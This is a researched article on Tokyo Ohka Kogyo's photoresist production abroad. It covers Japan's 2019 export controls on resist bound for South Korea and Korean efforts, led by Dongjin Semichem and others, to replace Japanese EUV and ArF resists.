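# Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's overseas production and supply-chain diversification after 2019

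## Photoresist and TOK's factories abroad before July 2019

Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK) is a Japanese chemical company based in Kawasaki. Its flagship product is photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid that chipmakers coat on silicon wafers to print circuit patterns. TOK is the world's largest producer, and its customers include Samsung Electronics and SK hynix in South Korea, TSMC in Taiwan and Intel in the United States, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Japan Business Trip' Kim Dong-yeon*. Photoresist is a chokepoint because a few Japanese firms make most of the world's supply, so they or their government can hold up everyone further down the supply chain. In July 2019 the Japanese government tightened export licensing on photoresist bound for South Korea. How much leverage this gave Japan depended on how quickly chipmakers could switch photoresists and where the Japanese firms had built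 their factories.

The American firm Kodak developed photoresist in the 1950s, and TOK began work on its own version in 1962, according to Murashige (2023) in *Trends in High-End Photoresists*, a study for Mizuho Bank. In 1968, TOK became the first Japanese firm to sell resist for semiconductors. The business journalist Hiroyuki Tamiya (田宮, 2025) writes in *世界シェア25％！ 東京応化工業が半導体｢EUVフォトレジスト｣で独走する理由* that Japanese chipmakers had until then imported all of their resist, most of it from Kodak.

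### How photoresist works

Chipmakers build a chip one layer at a time and print each layer's pattern by photolithography. To coat the wafer, a machine drops liquid resist on its centre and spins the wafer to spread the resist into an even film. During exposure, light shines through a photomask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and changes the chemistry of the resist wherever it lands. A developing liquid then dissolves the exposed areas if the resist is positive, the common kind today. A negative resist hardens where it is exposed, and the developing liquid washes away the rest. During etching, a gas or an acid removes material from the surface through the gaps in the resist, which protects the areas it still covers. The chipmaker then strips off the leftover resist and starts on the next layer.

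The developers and strippers in this sequence, and the related thinners, are high-purity chemicals, a separate class of product from resist. TOK also sells these, and some of its factories abroad made them for years before making any resist.

Most advanced resists are mixtures of a base polymer, a solvent, a sensitizer and a photoacid generator, which releases acid when energy reaches it. The acid breaks bonds in the polymer, making the exposed area soluble. Chemists call these resists "chemically amplified" because heating the wafer after exposure carries the reaction further than the light alone would.

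Types of resist differ in the wavelength of light they respond to. The smallest dimension a lithography machine can print, R, is given by the Rayleigh equation, R = k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture of the lens (roughly, how wide a cone of light it gathers) and k₁ is a coefficient for the process. Because a shorter wavelength gives a smaller R, the industry has moved from i-line light at 365 nanometres to KrF lasers at 248, ArF lasers at 193 and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5. The step from ArF to EUV would shrink R about fourteenfold if nothing else changed, but the real gain is smaller because EUV optics have a lower numerical aperture.

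Each new light source has required a new family of resists. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo developed a KrF resist in 1997 and an ArF resist in 2001, according to its *History*. It began selling EUV resist in 2018, according to its securities report, *有価証券報告書* (2019). Chipmakers put EUV lithography into practical use in 2019, the year of the export controls.

Smaller circuits let a chipmaker fit more transistors into the same area, and the transistors run faster and draw less power. AI processors depend on these gains because they do enormous numbers of calculations in parallel, and their power consumption limits how many a data centre can run. The advanced memory that supplies their data also needs dense circuits. A chip has many layers, and the chipmaker prints the finest with EUV and others with ArF or older light sources. Advanced chips therefore need both ArF and EUV resist, and ARC Watching's *半導体材料の開発、増設加速*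 (2024) calls the two indispensable for further miniaturization.

EUV resist is also the hardest to make. Murashige describes a trade-off between resolution, sensitivity and the smoothness of the printed lines, where improving one tends to worsen another. EUV also has its own source of blur. Its photons knock electrons out of the polymer, and these travel a short way before they trigger the acid, so the reaction happens slightly to one side of where the light fell. Metal oxide resist (MOR), a newer type that uses compounds of metals such as tin, largely avoids this blurring, but chipmakers would need new supporting materials and equipment to use it.

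### Why a chipmaker cannot simply change supplier

Two resists for the same wavelength are not interchangeable. *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019), a working paper by staff of the US International Trade Commission, describes how a chipmaker chooses one. The chipmaker sends the resist maker a specification and asks for samples, tests them, and sends the most promising back for refinement, which takes weeks or months. If a refined sample works, the two companies need several more months to show that the resist maker can mass-produce it at the same quality. Testing on the chipmaker's own line is called qualification, and a chipmaker that changes supplier has to repeat it, even for a resist with nominally the same formula.

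Yokogawa, which supplied the control systems for TOK's factory in Taiwan, published a case study titled *TOK Taiwan Tongluo Plant*, in which the factory's manager explained that TOK adjusts its product to the properties each customer wants. A batch takes about two weeks to make. The factory keeps records that trace every bottle back to its raw materials, because a small change in an ingredient can affect the customer's chips.

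If no suitable resist exists, someone has to develop one before it can be qualified. TOK said this could take up to two years, the Taipei Times reported in August 2019. TOK had an interest in making its products sound hard to copy, but its estimate is consistent with the months that Goodman and colleagues found were needed for sampling and scale-up alone. Industry analysts told the same researchers that resist keeps for three to six months, and chipmakers usually buy it in small batches of 10 to 100 kilograms. A chipmaker that lost its only source of an advanced resist could therefore run on stock for six months at most, while developing a replacement from scratch might take two years.

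### Who held the market

Accounts of the 2019 dispute often cite a figure of 90 percent, but for different markets. Goodman and colleagues cited an estimate from Japanese media that Japan produced about 90 percent of the world's photoresist. In October 2019, The Japan Times put the combined share of TOK, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical at roughly 90 percent, but only for EUV resist. Neither specified whether the share was by value or by volume.

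The EUV figure is more secure, because the Taipei Times also named the same three firms as the only suppliers of high-quality EUV resist at the time. The figure for all resist is harder to reconcile with another estimate that Goodman and colleagues cite, from market research, that four firms, only two of them Japanese, held more than 75 percent of the market. Market researchers define "photoresist" differently, and some include the accompanying chemicals or the resists for displays and circuit boards.

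Over 90 percent of the photoresist that Korea imported in 2018 came from Japan. This figure covers only imports, so it excludes any resist that Korean chipmakers bought from factories inside Korea. Those factories included one owned by TOK and the plants of the Korean firm Dongjin Semichem, which supplied Samsung with resist for coarser patterns.

More recent estimates are similar. In November 2025, Tamiya estimated that five Japanese firms held about 90 percent of the world photoresist market, with TOK first at 25 percent, again without saying whether by value or volume. Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era* attributes about 90 percent of the EUV resist market to TOK, JSR and Shin-Etsu, citing the research firm QYResearch. TOK led before EUV too, ranking first in 2014 by sales volume in ArF, KrF and older resists, according to its *Annual Report 2015* (2015).

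### Oregon and Taiwan

TOK had been building factories abroad since the early 1990s, so a Japanese firm's share of the market is not the same as Japan's share of production. The first was in Oregon, where TOK's American subsidiary opened a plant in May 1993. In May 1997, the subsidiary completed TOK's first semiconductor photoresist plant outside Japan on the same site. The Oregon site has kept to older products in TOK's range. It makes i-line resist and high-purity chemicals for customers in the United States and Europe, according to Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *Sites Overseas*.

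The Oregon plant contracted in the mid-2010s. In June 2016 a state official petitioned for federal assistance for its workers, and the US Department of Labor granted the petition that August in its *Certification Regarding Eligibility To Apply for Worker Adjustment Assistance* (2016). The Department found that the subsidiary's sales or output of specialty chemicals had fallen, that customers had increased their imports of similar or competing chemicals, and that these imports had contributed importantly to the loss of work.

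The Department certified the workers because of customers' imports. It did not find that TOK had moved production to Asia, which would have been a separate ground under US trade law. A new TOK factory had opened in Taiwan in November 2014, and the certification covers workers who lost their jobs from June 2015, but the Department named neither the product nor the foreign supplier. The imports may have come from TOK's other plants or from a competitor. The finding does show that some of the Oregon site's customers could replace local supply with imports, so a nearby factory did not guarantee their business. TOK kept the site and in 2018 was spending money there on more capacity for high-purity chemicals.

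TOK Taiwan began in January 1998 as a joint venture with Chang Chun Petrochemical, a Taiwanese chemical company. Its first factory, in Miaoli, opened in November 1999 and made thinners and strippers. In 2003 the partners decided to double its capacity for high-purity chemicals, mainly to serve makers of liquid crystal displays (Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, *台湾での事業拡大に関するお知らせ*, 2003). TOK did not start making resists in Taiwan until November 2014, at a new plant in Tongluo, also in Miaoli County. According to Yokogawa, TOK chose local production to work more closely with its Taiwanese customers and learn what they would need next. The plant soon ran at full capacity with an almost entirely local staff, and in November 2016 TOK added a second factory there, planned for resist-related chemicals.

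TOK had a clear commercial reason to be in Taiwan. According to TOK's accounts, TSMC alone bought ¥24.6 billion of its products in 2018, or 23.4 percent of the group's sales.

### TOKAM, the Korean plant

TOK had followed the same reasoning slightly earlier in South Korea. On 16 August 2012 its board approved a Korean subsidiary, called TOK Advanced Materials (TOKAM) in English, to develop, make and sell photoresist in Incheon, the port city west of Seoul. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *韓国における合弁会社設立と業務提携に関するお知らせ* (2012) lists the aims as meeting rising Korean demand, expanding the overseas business and securing stable supply.

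Samsung C&T, a trading and construction company in the Samsung group, was a co-owner of TOKAM almost from the start. TOK planned to found TOKAM with 81 billion won of its own capital and then have it issue new shares worth 9 billion won to Samsung C&T, which left TOK with 90 percent and Samsung C&T with 10. Samsung C&T's Japanese arm already bought resist and related chemicals from TOK and was one of its main customers for products bound for Korea. Samsung Electronics, a sister company of Samsung C&T and TOK's most important Korean customer, held no shares in TOKAM.

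TOK held the completion ceremony for its Korean plant on 10 October 2013. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's notice of the ceremony, *韓国・ＴＯＫ尖端材料株式会社の竣工式開催に関するお知らせ* (2013), dates the start of business to July 2013, but the company's chronology puts the start of development, manufacturing and sales in November. The later date is more plausible for production because it follows the ceremony. Either way, TOK was making photoresist in Korea, where it had gone to be close to its customers, nearly six years before Japan tightened its export licensing.

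By the end of 2018 TOK's three main overseas subsidiaries looked like this:

| Subsidiary | TOK's stake | Sales, 2018 | Employees | Products made locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Ohka Kogyo America | 100% | ¥12.6 billion | 113 | i-line resist, high-purity chemicals |
| TOK Taiwan | 70% | ¥39.5 billion | 175 | Resist, high-purity chemicals |
| TOKAM | 90% | ¥12.5 billion | 121 | Resist |

Together they brought in about 61 percent of the group's sales of ¥105.3 billion. The share manufactured abroad was smaller, because all three also resold products from TOK's Japanese factories.

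In December 2018, seven months before the controls, TOK began a ¥5.5 billion project to double TOKAM's resist capacity at Incheon within a year, so the expansion was not a response to the dispute. The project's budget was about two-thirds of the ¥8.3 billion at which TOK then valued the subsidiary's buildings, machinery and land.

Goodman and colleagues listed TOK's foreign resist plants in October 2019 but noted that the plants did not necessarily make EUV resist. TOK makes EUV resist in Japan, at Koriyama in Fukushima Prefecture, alongside ArF and KrF resists, as it confirmed in its *Notice regarding Construction of New Manufacturing Building in Koriyama Plant*. Resist from Koriyama needed a Japanese export licence to reach a Korean chipmaker, while resist from Incheon did not.

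## Japan's export controls and the supply of Korean chipmakers, 2019 to 2023

On 1 July 2019 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced that exporters would need individual licences to send photoresist, hydrogen fluoride or fluorinated polyimide to South Korea. Chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride to etch and clean wafers, and display makers use fluorinated polyimide in screens. The rule took effect on 4 July and also covered the technology for making the three materials. METI set out the rule in *「輸出貿易管理令の運用について」等の一部を改正する通達について* (2019), a notice that also moved the handling of applications from regional offices to the ministry's headquarters.

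Until then, exporters had shipped these materials under bulk licences that lasted up to three years, according to EY's *Japan announces stringent licensing procedures for exports to Korea* (2019). Under an individual licence, METI officials repeat the exporter's checks. The exporter submits the contract and a certificate in which the buyer promises not to use the material for military purposes or pass it on without consent.

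METI's standard time for a review was 90 days. The Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), a Japanese body that advises exporters, wrote in *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019) that most reviews would take less time. EY expected a review to take more than a month. When METI announced the measure, people in the industry told Goodman and colleagues that a licence might take three months or longer, and that Korean factories could run out of supplies in the meantime.

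Accounts also differ on how often an exporter had to apply for a licence. Goodman and colleagues wrote that each shipment needed one, but CISTEC explained that a licence covered a contract and could last as long as the contract. CISTEC wanted to calm fears about the measure, but its account better fits what followed, since one licence in August 2019 reportedly covered six months of supply.

### Which resists needed a licence

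METI's notice refers to an entry in Japan's list of controlled goods, and that entry covered only some resists. According to EY, the main categories were positive resists optimised for wavelengths of at least 15 but less than 193 nanometres, and all resists optimised for wavelengths between 1 and 15 nanometres. The entry also covered certain resists for electron beams, ion beams, surface imaging and imprint lithography, in which a mould presses the pattern into the resist.

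EUV resist fell within these limits because EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ArF resist, used with light at exactly 193 nanometres, fell just outside them, and KrF and i-line resists were further outside. ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper, confirmed in November 2019 that Japan was regulating EUV resist but not ArF resist. The limits came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries on arms and goods with military uses, so Japan had not drawn them up with Korea in mind.

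Of the ArF, KrF and EUV resists that TOK made at Koriyama, only EUV resist needed an individual licence for export to Korea. Japan supplied more than 90 percent of Korea's resist imports, but that figure includes all the older types, so it overstates how much of the supply the measure put at risk. Memory chips were Korea's main chip export, and ETNews reported that chipmakers mostly used ArF light to make them. Samsung was using EUV for its newer business of making advanced processors for other companies. Korea depended just as heavily on Japanese firms for EUV resist, and ETNews reported that they supplied more than 90 percent of it.

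### Japan's reasons and Korea's objection

METI gave two reasons in its notice. The first was that trust between the two countries had been badly damaged, which made it hard to rely on Korea's cooperation in export control. The second was that "inappropriate" cases, which METI did not describe, had occurred in exports involving Korea. Japanese officials later added that Korea's controls were too weak to stop sensitive materials from reaching third countries.

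The Korean government called the measure retaliation for Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work before and during the Second World War. Japan held that the two countries had settled the matter when they restored diplomatic relations, according to the Bangladeshi news agency BSS. Korea started a dispute at the World Trade Organization in September 2019, and the two governments held consultations there that autumn, according to METI.

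METI's wording gives Korea's view some support, since the ministry cited a general loss of trust, which is a political complaint, and published no details of the cases. Chipmakers had reason to worry whatever the motive. Industry representatives told Goodman and colleagues that they took the measure as a sign that a government would exploit weak points in the supply chain over an unrelated dispute. They also expected Korean buyers to remain uneasy even if Japan granted every licence, because its licensing might change with the political mood.

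### How Samsung and SK hynix kept their supply

In July 2019 an unnamed industry source told The Elec, a Korean trade publication, that SK hynix might have to shut down production lines because it bought supplies only as it needed them. Samsung had its own warehouse and faced less immediate risk. Both companies sent buyers to Japan to secure what supplies they could. The warning came before it was widely understood that ArF resist was exempt from the controls, and hydrogen fluoride was the more serious concern for a memory maker like SK hynix.

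METI granted the first licence on 8 August, five weeks after the rule took effect. Korea's prime minister, Lee Nak-yon, said it was for EUV resist, according to The Korea Times' *Japan approves chip material export to Seoul* (2019), and Japanese newspapers named Samsung as the likely buyer. Hiroshige Seko, the Japanese trade minister, presented the licence as proof that the measure was "not an export ban", the Taipei Times reported. He also warned that Japan might add more materials to the controls if it suspected improper shipments from Korea.

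A second approval followed on 19 August. It gave Samsung enough resist for six months, according to a Korean broadcast cited in SamMobile's *Samsung secures 6 months’ worth of photoresist amid trade restrictions* (2019). Resist keeps for only three to six months, so Samsung could hardly have stockpiled more.

Samsung had also found a supplier in Belgium. *Imec jv said to be supplying photoresist to Samsung* (2019) reported that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei believed it to be the EUV Resist Manufacturing & Qualification Center (RMQC). JSR had set up RMQC three years earlier as a joint venture with imec, a Belgian research centre for chip technology. Resist made there was not exported from Japan, so it did not need an export licence from METI. Wccftech's *Japan Stalls Vital Chemical Exports To South Korean Chipmakers* reported that JSR had said its Belgian plant could supply Korean customers.

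The logistics company DHL repeated a report that Samsung had bought up to ten months' worth of photoresist from a Belgian firm. Photoresist spoils quickly, so the purchase was more likely a contract for regular deliveries than a single stockpile.

Japan's share of Korea's photoresist imports fell from 92 percent in the first half of 2019 to 85 percent between July and November, according to Moon, in *Dongjin Semichem Expands Domestic Photoresist Factory Despite Japanese Regulations*. Moon listed RMQC in Belgium, DuPont in the United States and Merck in Germany among the new sources. Trade statistics record the country that resist comes from, so buying from RMQC lowered Korea's measured dependence on Japan even though a Japanese company part-owned the plant. The statistics also combine all types of resist, so they do not show how far Korea's dependence on Japan for EUV resist fell.

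There is no documented case of a Korean chip line stopping for lack of photoresist. Companies do not always announce stoppages, but the Korean government was pursuing a trade complaint and had good reason to publicise one. Instead, President Moon Jae-in said in August 2019 that there might be no actual damage in the end, and that the harm so far was uncertainty. By January 2020, Korea's vice minister for industry said that the supply of all three materials was becoming secure.

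The uncertainty also hurt Japanese suppliers. The Taipei Times reported that Korean chipmakers asked them to bring forward deliveries of silicon wafers and polishing slurries, which METI had not restricted, and that Samsung stepped up its tests of resists from outside Japan. A source at one Japanese supplier predicted that the search for alternatives would hit the industry "like a body blow". People in the industry compared this search to Japan's own search for new suppliers after China restricted rare earth exports about a decade earlier.

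### The easing of 2019 and the lifting of 2023

METI relaxed the rule for photoresist within six months, but took more than three years to restore the earlier system. For EUV resist, the stages were:

| From | What a Japanese exporter could use to ship to Korea |
|---|---|
| Before 4 July 2019 | A bulk licence |
| 4 July 2019 | Individual licences only |
| 20 December 2019 | Individual licences, or a bulk licence for sales to an established customer |
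| 23 March 2023 | A bulk licence, if the exporter had strict internal controls |
| 21 July 2023 | A bulk licence, even with simpler internal controls |

Japan eased its export controls only narrowly in December 2019. According to Dawn's *Japan eases export controls against South Korea* (2019), METI said it was granting one company a bulk licence of up to three years for sales to one Korean partner, because the two had a good record. The report named neither company. Hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide stayed under the July rule. Reuters' *Amid Trade Row With Japan, South Korea Gains DuPont Investment* (2020) reported that Korea's industry minister, Sung Yoon-mo, called the change partial progress and "not a fundamental solution".

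In March 2023 METI made all three materials and their technology eligible for bulk licences again and let its regional offices resume handling applications, as announced in *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice on the Operation* (2023). A week earlier, its officials had spent three days reviewing Korea's export controls with their Korean counterparts. The ministry concluded that Korea had improved its management and screening, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Eases Chip-Linked Export Controls against S. Korea* (2023). In July 2023 Japan also restored Korea to its list of preferred trading partners, after removing it in August 2019.

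Japan relaxed the controls twice, both times as its relations with Korea were improving. The first relaxation came days before the two countries' leaders were due to meet in China, although METI denied any connection. This timing fits Korea's view that the controls were political, but it does not rule out METI's explanation, since better relations also allowed the two ministries to resume their talks on export control.

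Exporters still need a licence for EUV resist under the 2023 rules. METI could require individual licences again by amending its notices, a change that took effect three days after it was announced in 2019.

### TOK's output at Incheon

When the controls began, TOK said that it could maximise output at its existing Korean plant, Wccftech reported. TOK could still ship ArF and older resists from Japan, so customers did not need Korean production of these to avoid the licensing rule. However, production at Incheon protected them against the wider restrictions that Seko had threatened.

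By September 2021 TOK had spent billions of yen to double Incheon's capacity from its 2018 level, according to KED Global's *Sumitomo Chemical to build $90 million photoresist plant in S.Korea* (2021). The Korean business outlet presented this as one of several Japanese investments made in Korea under the export controls, but it was probably describing the expansion that TOK began in December 2018, before the controls. TOK's later plant at Pyeongtaek is a separate investment.

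The plans of Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's competitors are better evidence of a response to the controls than its own. According to ETNews, JSR was considering in November 2019 making ArF resist at Ochang, where it already had a plant for display materials, and had told Samsung about the plan. In 2021 Sumitomo Chemical decided to spend more than ¥10 billion on an ArF plant in Korea, its first resist factory outside Japan. Neither company needed a Korean factory to avoid individual licensing, since ArF resist was exempt. JSR wanted to protect its sales as Samsung looked for other suppliers. Industry experts told KED Global that Sumitomo was responding largely to Korean firms' plans to make ArF resist themselves.

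No published source establishes whether TOK's Incheon plant made EUV resist in these years, or when it might have started. TOK's corporate profile states that chipmakers adopted its EUV resist for full-scale mass production in 2019, but does not name the plant that made it. A directory entry from SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, states that TOK makes "state-of-the-art" resists at its plants in Japan and Korea, which could mean EUV or ArF.

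In August 2019, Samsung was obtaining EUV resist from Japan under licence and from Belgium. It would have had less need of either source if TOK had been making enough nearby, which suggests that TOK's Incheon plant was not supplying the resist in quantity at the time. The evidence is indirect, because Samsung might have needed another maker's resist for a particular layer even if TOK had one available.

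TOK's direct exposure to the controls was probably small, because its EUV business was new and it could still export its older resists to Korea freely. Makers of hydrogen fluoride were more exposed, and KED Global reported that revenue fell significantly at two of them, Stella Chemifa and Morita Chemical.

### What a factory in Korea changes in law

Although resist made at Incheon needed no Japanese licence, METI could still control what the factory received from Japan.

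According to METI's announcement, the 2019 rule covered manufacturing know-how for the controlled resists, including know-how that accompanied exported equipment. If TOK had wanted to start making EUV resist at Incheon after July 2019, it would have needed permission to send the formula and process from Japan. METI's December 2019 amendment eased the rule only for the resist itself, so the technology apparently stayed under individual licensing until March 2023. The rule did not affect know-how that TOK had already transferred, and TOKAM could continue making its existing products.

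A local factory is a more secure source of today's resists than of the next generation. As long as TOK develops new resists in Japan, a factory abroad depends on know-how that Japan can place under export controls.

Japan controlled the ingredients of resists less strictly than finished resists. The entry in its control list covers finished resists and wafers or other substrates coated with them, but does not mention the polymers or photoacid generators used to make resists. CISTEC confirmed that METI did not put any further materials under individual licensing when it removed Korea from the preferred list in August 2019. Unless another entry covered a particular ingredient, TOK could normally send it to Incheon without a licence.

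Removing Korea from the preferred list brought unlisted goods exported there under Japan's catch-all controls. Under these controls, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the goods may contribute to weapons development, or if METI informs it that it needs one. CISTEC wrote that such cases were uncommon and had to rest on a specific concern about the transaction. Even so, the second condition gave METI the legal power to intervene in a shipment of ingredients to a Korean factory. METI lost that power on 21 July 2023, when the catch-all controls stopped applying to Korea.

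## Korea's attempt to replace Japanese photoresist, 2019 to 2026

In August 2019, a month after Japan tightened its export controls, the Korean government announced that it would spend about 7.8 trillion won over seven years on research into industrial materials, parts and equipment. It picked 100 products for which Korea relied heavily on imports, and aimed to secure the supply of 20 within a year and the other 80 within five years. Korea could do this by buying from a third country, attracting a foreign factory, or localization, in which a domestic firm's product replaces a foreign one. Japan's share of Korea's imports of the 100 products fell from 32.6 percent in 2018 to 21.9 percent in 2022, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Negotiations on Lifting Korea-Japan Export Restrictions*.

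Korean chipmakers had stayed with Japanese suppliers mainly because testing a substitute meant stopping a working production line, a problem that research money did not address. Murashige's *韓国向け輸出管理厳格化措置がもたらした半導体素材産業への影響* (2023), an earlier study for Mizuho Bank, argues that Samsung and SK hynix had known the risk since at least 2011, when an earthquake in Japan disrupted their supplies. Japanese firms were reluctant to produce in Korea because they feared technology leaks. The chipmakers also tried to bring on other suppliers, but the need to halt production for testing gave them little incentive to adopt the substitutes. Murashige was writing chiefly about hydrogen fluoride, but testing a new resist interrupts production in the same way. The export controls gave chipmakers sufficient reason to accept that interruption.

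Samsung's most useful contribution was access to its production lines, because a resist maker the size of Dongjin Semichem, Korea's main producer, could not afford its own EUV machine to test its products. An EUV machine cost 150 billion to 200 billion won in 2023, according to The Elec, while Dongjin had spent 20 billion won on an entire resist plant in 2021.

### Dongjin Semichem, from KrF to EUV

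Dongjin Semichem started in 1967 as a maker of blowing agents, the chemicals that turn plastic into foam, and developed Korea's first photoresist in 1989, according to its *2026 Investor Relations* (2026). By 2019 it had an established business in KrF resist. Its strongest product is a thick KrF resist for 3D NAND, a type of flash memory with cells stacked vertically. Etching through a tall stack takes so long that a thin film of resist would wear away before the end. Manufacturers use more of this resist as they add layers, so Dongjin's sales can grow even if circuits don't get finer.

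Dongjin claims first place in the world market for 3D NAND KrF resist. The Korean government named the resist a "World-Class Product" in November 2025, but this only weakly supports the claim, since a product can qualify with a top-five rank and a 5 percent market share. Exports totaled $185.9 million over the three years to 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Dongjin Semichem Photoresist Newly Selected as World-Class Product*.

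Dongjin moved next to ArF immersion resist. Immersion lithography fills the gap between the lens and the wafer with a liquid, which raises the numerical aperture and allows the same 193-nanometre light to print finer lines. Samsung bought this resist mainly from foreign companies until Dongjin began supplying its production lines at the end of 2020, ETNews reported. In May 2021 Dongjin opened a new plant at Hwaseong, south of Seoul, with a capacity of 32,000 gallons a month, four times its previous capacity. ArF resist was exempt from Japan's export controls, so Dongjin was reducing Korea's dependence on imports that the controls had threatened but not restricted.

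For its EUV resist, Dongjin used its own ArF exposure machine and the EUV equipment at imec in Belgium, then tested the resist on Samsung's EUV line. In December 2021 ETNews reported that the resist had passed Samsung's qualification, citing an industry official familiar with the matter. Samsung and Dongjin declined to comment. Dongjin's share price jumped, but a company official still could not confirm the news, according to Yoo in *Dongjin Semichem Rewrites Record High*.

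Later reports make the qualification credible. Jang (2023) wrote in *Dongjin Semichem developing inorganic, dry EUV photoresists* that Dongjin had launched an EUV resist in 2022 and was supplying it to an unnamed customer for making DRAM, the working memory of computers. Dongjin now tells investors that it mass-produces EUV resist.

In 2023 Kim Jeong-shik, a manager at Dongjin, told an industry conference that the company's EUV resist needed a dose of 40 to 50 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²), down from 80 in 2020, The Elec reported. The dose is the light energy per unit area needed to print the pattern properly. An EUV machine has limited power, so halving the dose roughly halves the exposure time. Output per hour less than doubles because the machine also spends time moving and aligning wafers, but even a modest gain is valuable on such expensive equipment.

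A lower dose also means fewer photons. Each EUV photon carries about 92 electronvolts, so a dose of 80 mJ/cm² delivers about 54 photons per square nanometre, and a dose of 40 mJ/cm² about 27. Photons arrive at random, and a count that averages N typically varies by √N. Halving the dose therefore raises the relative variation from about 14 percent (1/√54) to about 19 percent (1/√27), which tends to roughen the edges of the printed lines. The Elec reported that Dongjin had also improved resolution and roughness, but gave no figures for either. It gave no doses for Japanese resists, so Dongjin's progress since 2020 does not show how close it had come to TOK.

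### Dongjin's position in 2025 and 2026

Dongjin has not published its EUV sales, its share of the EUV market or which chip layers customers use its resist for. Estimates for its rivals limit how large its share could be. SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025) put the combined EUV resist market share of TOK, JSR and Shin-Etsu at 97 percent, while the QYResearch estimate in Digital Today was about 90 percent for 2025. All other makers, including Dongjin, would then have had a combined share of about 3 to 10 percent. SemiMedia also reported that more than 90 percent of Korea's EUV resist still came from abroad.

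Industry sources told Digital Today in 2026 that Korean photoresist development was still at the level of general-purpose EUV. They expected chipmakers using the newest EUV machines, which have a larger numerical aperture (High-NA), to struggle to produce enough working chips without Japanese materials. Dongjin may therefore be supplying photoresist for less demanding EUV layers in memory chips, though no one has publicly identified those layers.

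Dongjin Semichem's spending also suggests that EUV resist is not yet its main source of growth. It has spent about 260 billion won on plants in Texas for high-purity sulphuric acid and thinner, 13 times the cost of its Hwaseong resist plant. In November 2025 the head of its semiconductor materials division, Kim Jaehyun, called the thinner business, which will serve Samsung's new factory at Taylor, a key driver of growth. Kim listed new EUV materials among technologies still in development, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Dongjin Semichem*.

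Dongjin's total sales were about 1.19 trillion won in 2025, excluding Chinese subsidiaries that it is selling. In the first quarter of 2026 they rose 13 percent from a year earlier to 328 billion won, which Dongjin attributed to larger volumes of resist and thinner and to a weaker won. Samsung Electronics, which as a buyer benefits from having a second source, also owned 4.8 percent of Dongjin in March 2026.

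### SK and the ingredient makers

SK Materials, a chemical company in the same group as SK hynix, started developing EUV resist in 2020. Park reported in *Domestic Production of EUV Photoresist Within Two Years* that Samsung and SK hynix had agreed to test its samples, and that people in the industry expected a product within two years instead of the five they had first predicted. That forecast appears to have been too optimistic, since The Elec's list of EUV resist producers three years later included only Dongjin and the three Japanese leaders. KED Global reported that SK Materials had also put 40 billion won into a plan to make 50,000 gallons of ArF resist a year from 2022.

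Other Korean firms have worked on photoresist ingredients. Chemtronics makes PGMEA, a solvent that accounts for 70 to 80 percent of a photoresist, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chemtronics Achieves Korea's First 99.999% Purity 'Milestone'*. The company used to buy PGMEA from Japan and Taiwan and refine it. By November 2023 it had produced its own in trials at 99.999 percent purity, and it planned to start mass production in the first half of 2024. Kim (2023), in *Chemtronics readies to produce key solvent for photoresists*, attributed Korea's slow progress in making its own photoresist to the difficulty of producing such pure solvent.

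Photoresist is mostly solvent, with the polymer and the photoacid generator as its chemically active ingredients. Samyang NC Chem, which supplies key ingredients for KrF resist, had begun mass-producing EUV resist ingredients by the end of 2024, according to Tsai's *Samyang NC Chem targets EUV leadership with 2025 production plans*. In September 2026, the broker Yuanta Securities predicted that Samyang NC Chem's growth would speed up in 2027 as it sold more ArF and EUV ingredients, according to Edaily's *삼양엔씨켐, 반도체 미세화·적층화 수혜* (2026).

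These firms have to match the close partnership between Japanese resist makers and their suppliers. According to Murashige, the newest chemically amplified resists need a separate reaction vessel for each polymer to keep out impurities, and suppliers must make smaller quantities of more varieties under stricter conditions. A supplier is more willing to take on that expense for a resist maker it trusts and has worked with for years.

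### Foreign factories and metal oxide resist

Foreign resist makers also expanded in Korea. The American company DuPont decided in January 2020 to develop and produce EUV resist at Cheonan. Japanese firms still held the entire world market for EUV resist in 2021, according to Fuji Keizai research cited by Murashige. Sumitomo Chemical planned to have its Korean ArF plant in full operation in 2024. KED Global reported that the plant and an expansion in Osaka would together raise the company's resist capacity to 2.5 times its 2019 level.

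In November 2024, JSR broke ground on a plant for metal oxide resist (MOR) at Ochang, in the city of Cheongju, and aimed to start mass production by 2026. The plant would be the first in the world to make MOR for semiconductors, according to Tsai and Li in *JSR sets up EUV photoresist plant in South Korea to meet semiconductor demand*. A senior Korean trade official attended the ceremony and promised policy support, five years after the Korean government had set out to reduce the country's reliance on Japanese suppliers such as JSR.

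Metal oxide resist (MOR) could weaken TOK's position because it requires different expertise. TOK has decades of experience controlling the acid reaction in chemically amplified resists, but in MOR, metal compounds link together and harden where EUV light strikes them. The need to requalify a new material normally protects the incumbent supplier. A chipmaker that switches a layer to MOR has to requalify whichever supplier it chooses, so the incumbent loses that protection.

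The companies best placed to gain from such a switch are Japan's JSR and the American equipment maker Lam Research, which Murashige identifies as the leaders in liquid and dry MOR respectively. JSR leads through Inpria, an American firm that it bought in 2021. Samsung and SK hynix had both invested in Inpria, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share*. In 2023 JSR agreed to a takeover by a fund affiliated with the Japanese government. Dry MOR, which a machine deposits on the wafer as a vapour, needs no liquid solvent, so it would also shrink the market that Chemtronics has just entered.

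Jang reported that Dongjin was developing both metal-based and dry EUV resists with a major customer by early 2023. A Korean firm might therefore still win a share, but it would start behind companies that had already built a lead. It is also uncertain whether metal oxide resist (MOR) will replace chemically amplified resist. Tsai and Li wrote that it was set to do so, but Murashige found in 2023 that neither type had an assured future at the finest dimensions. MOR can leave metal residue that causes defects, and chipmakers prefer the resists they know.

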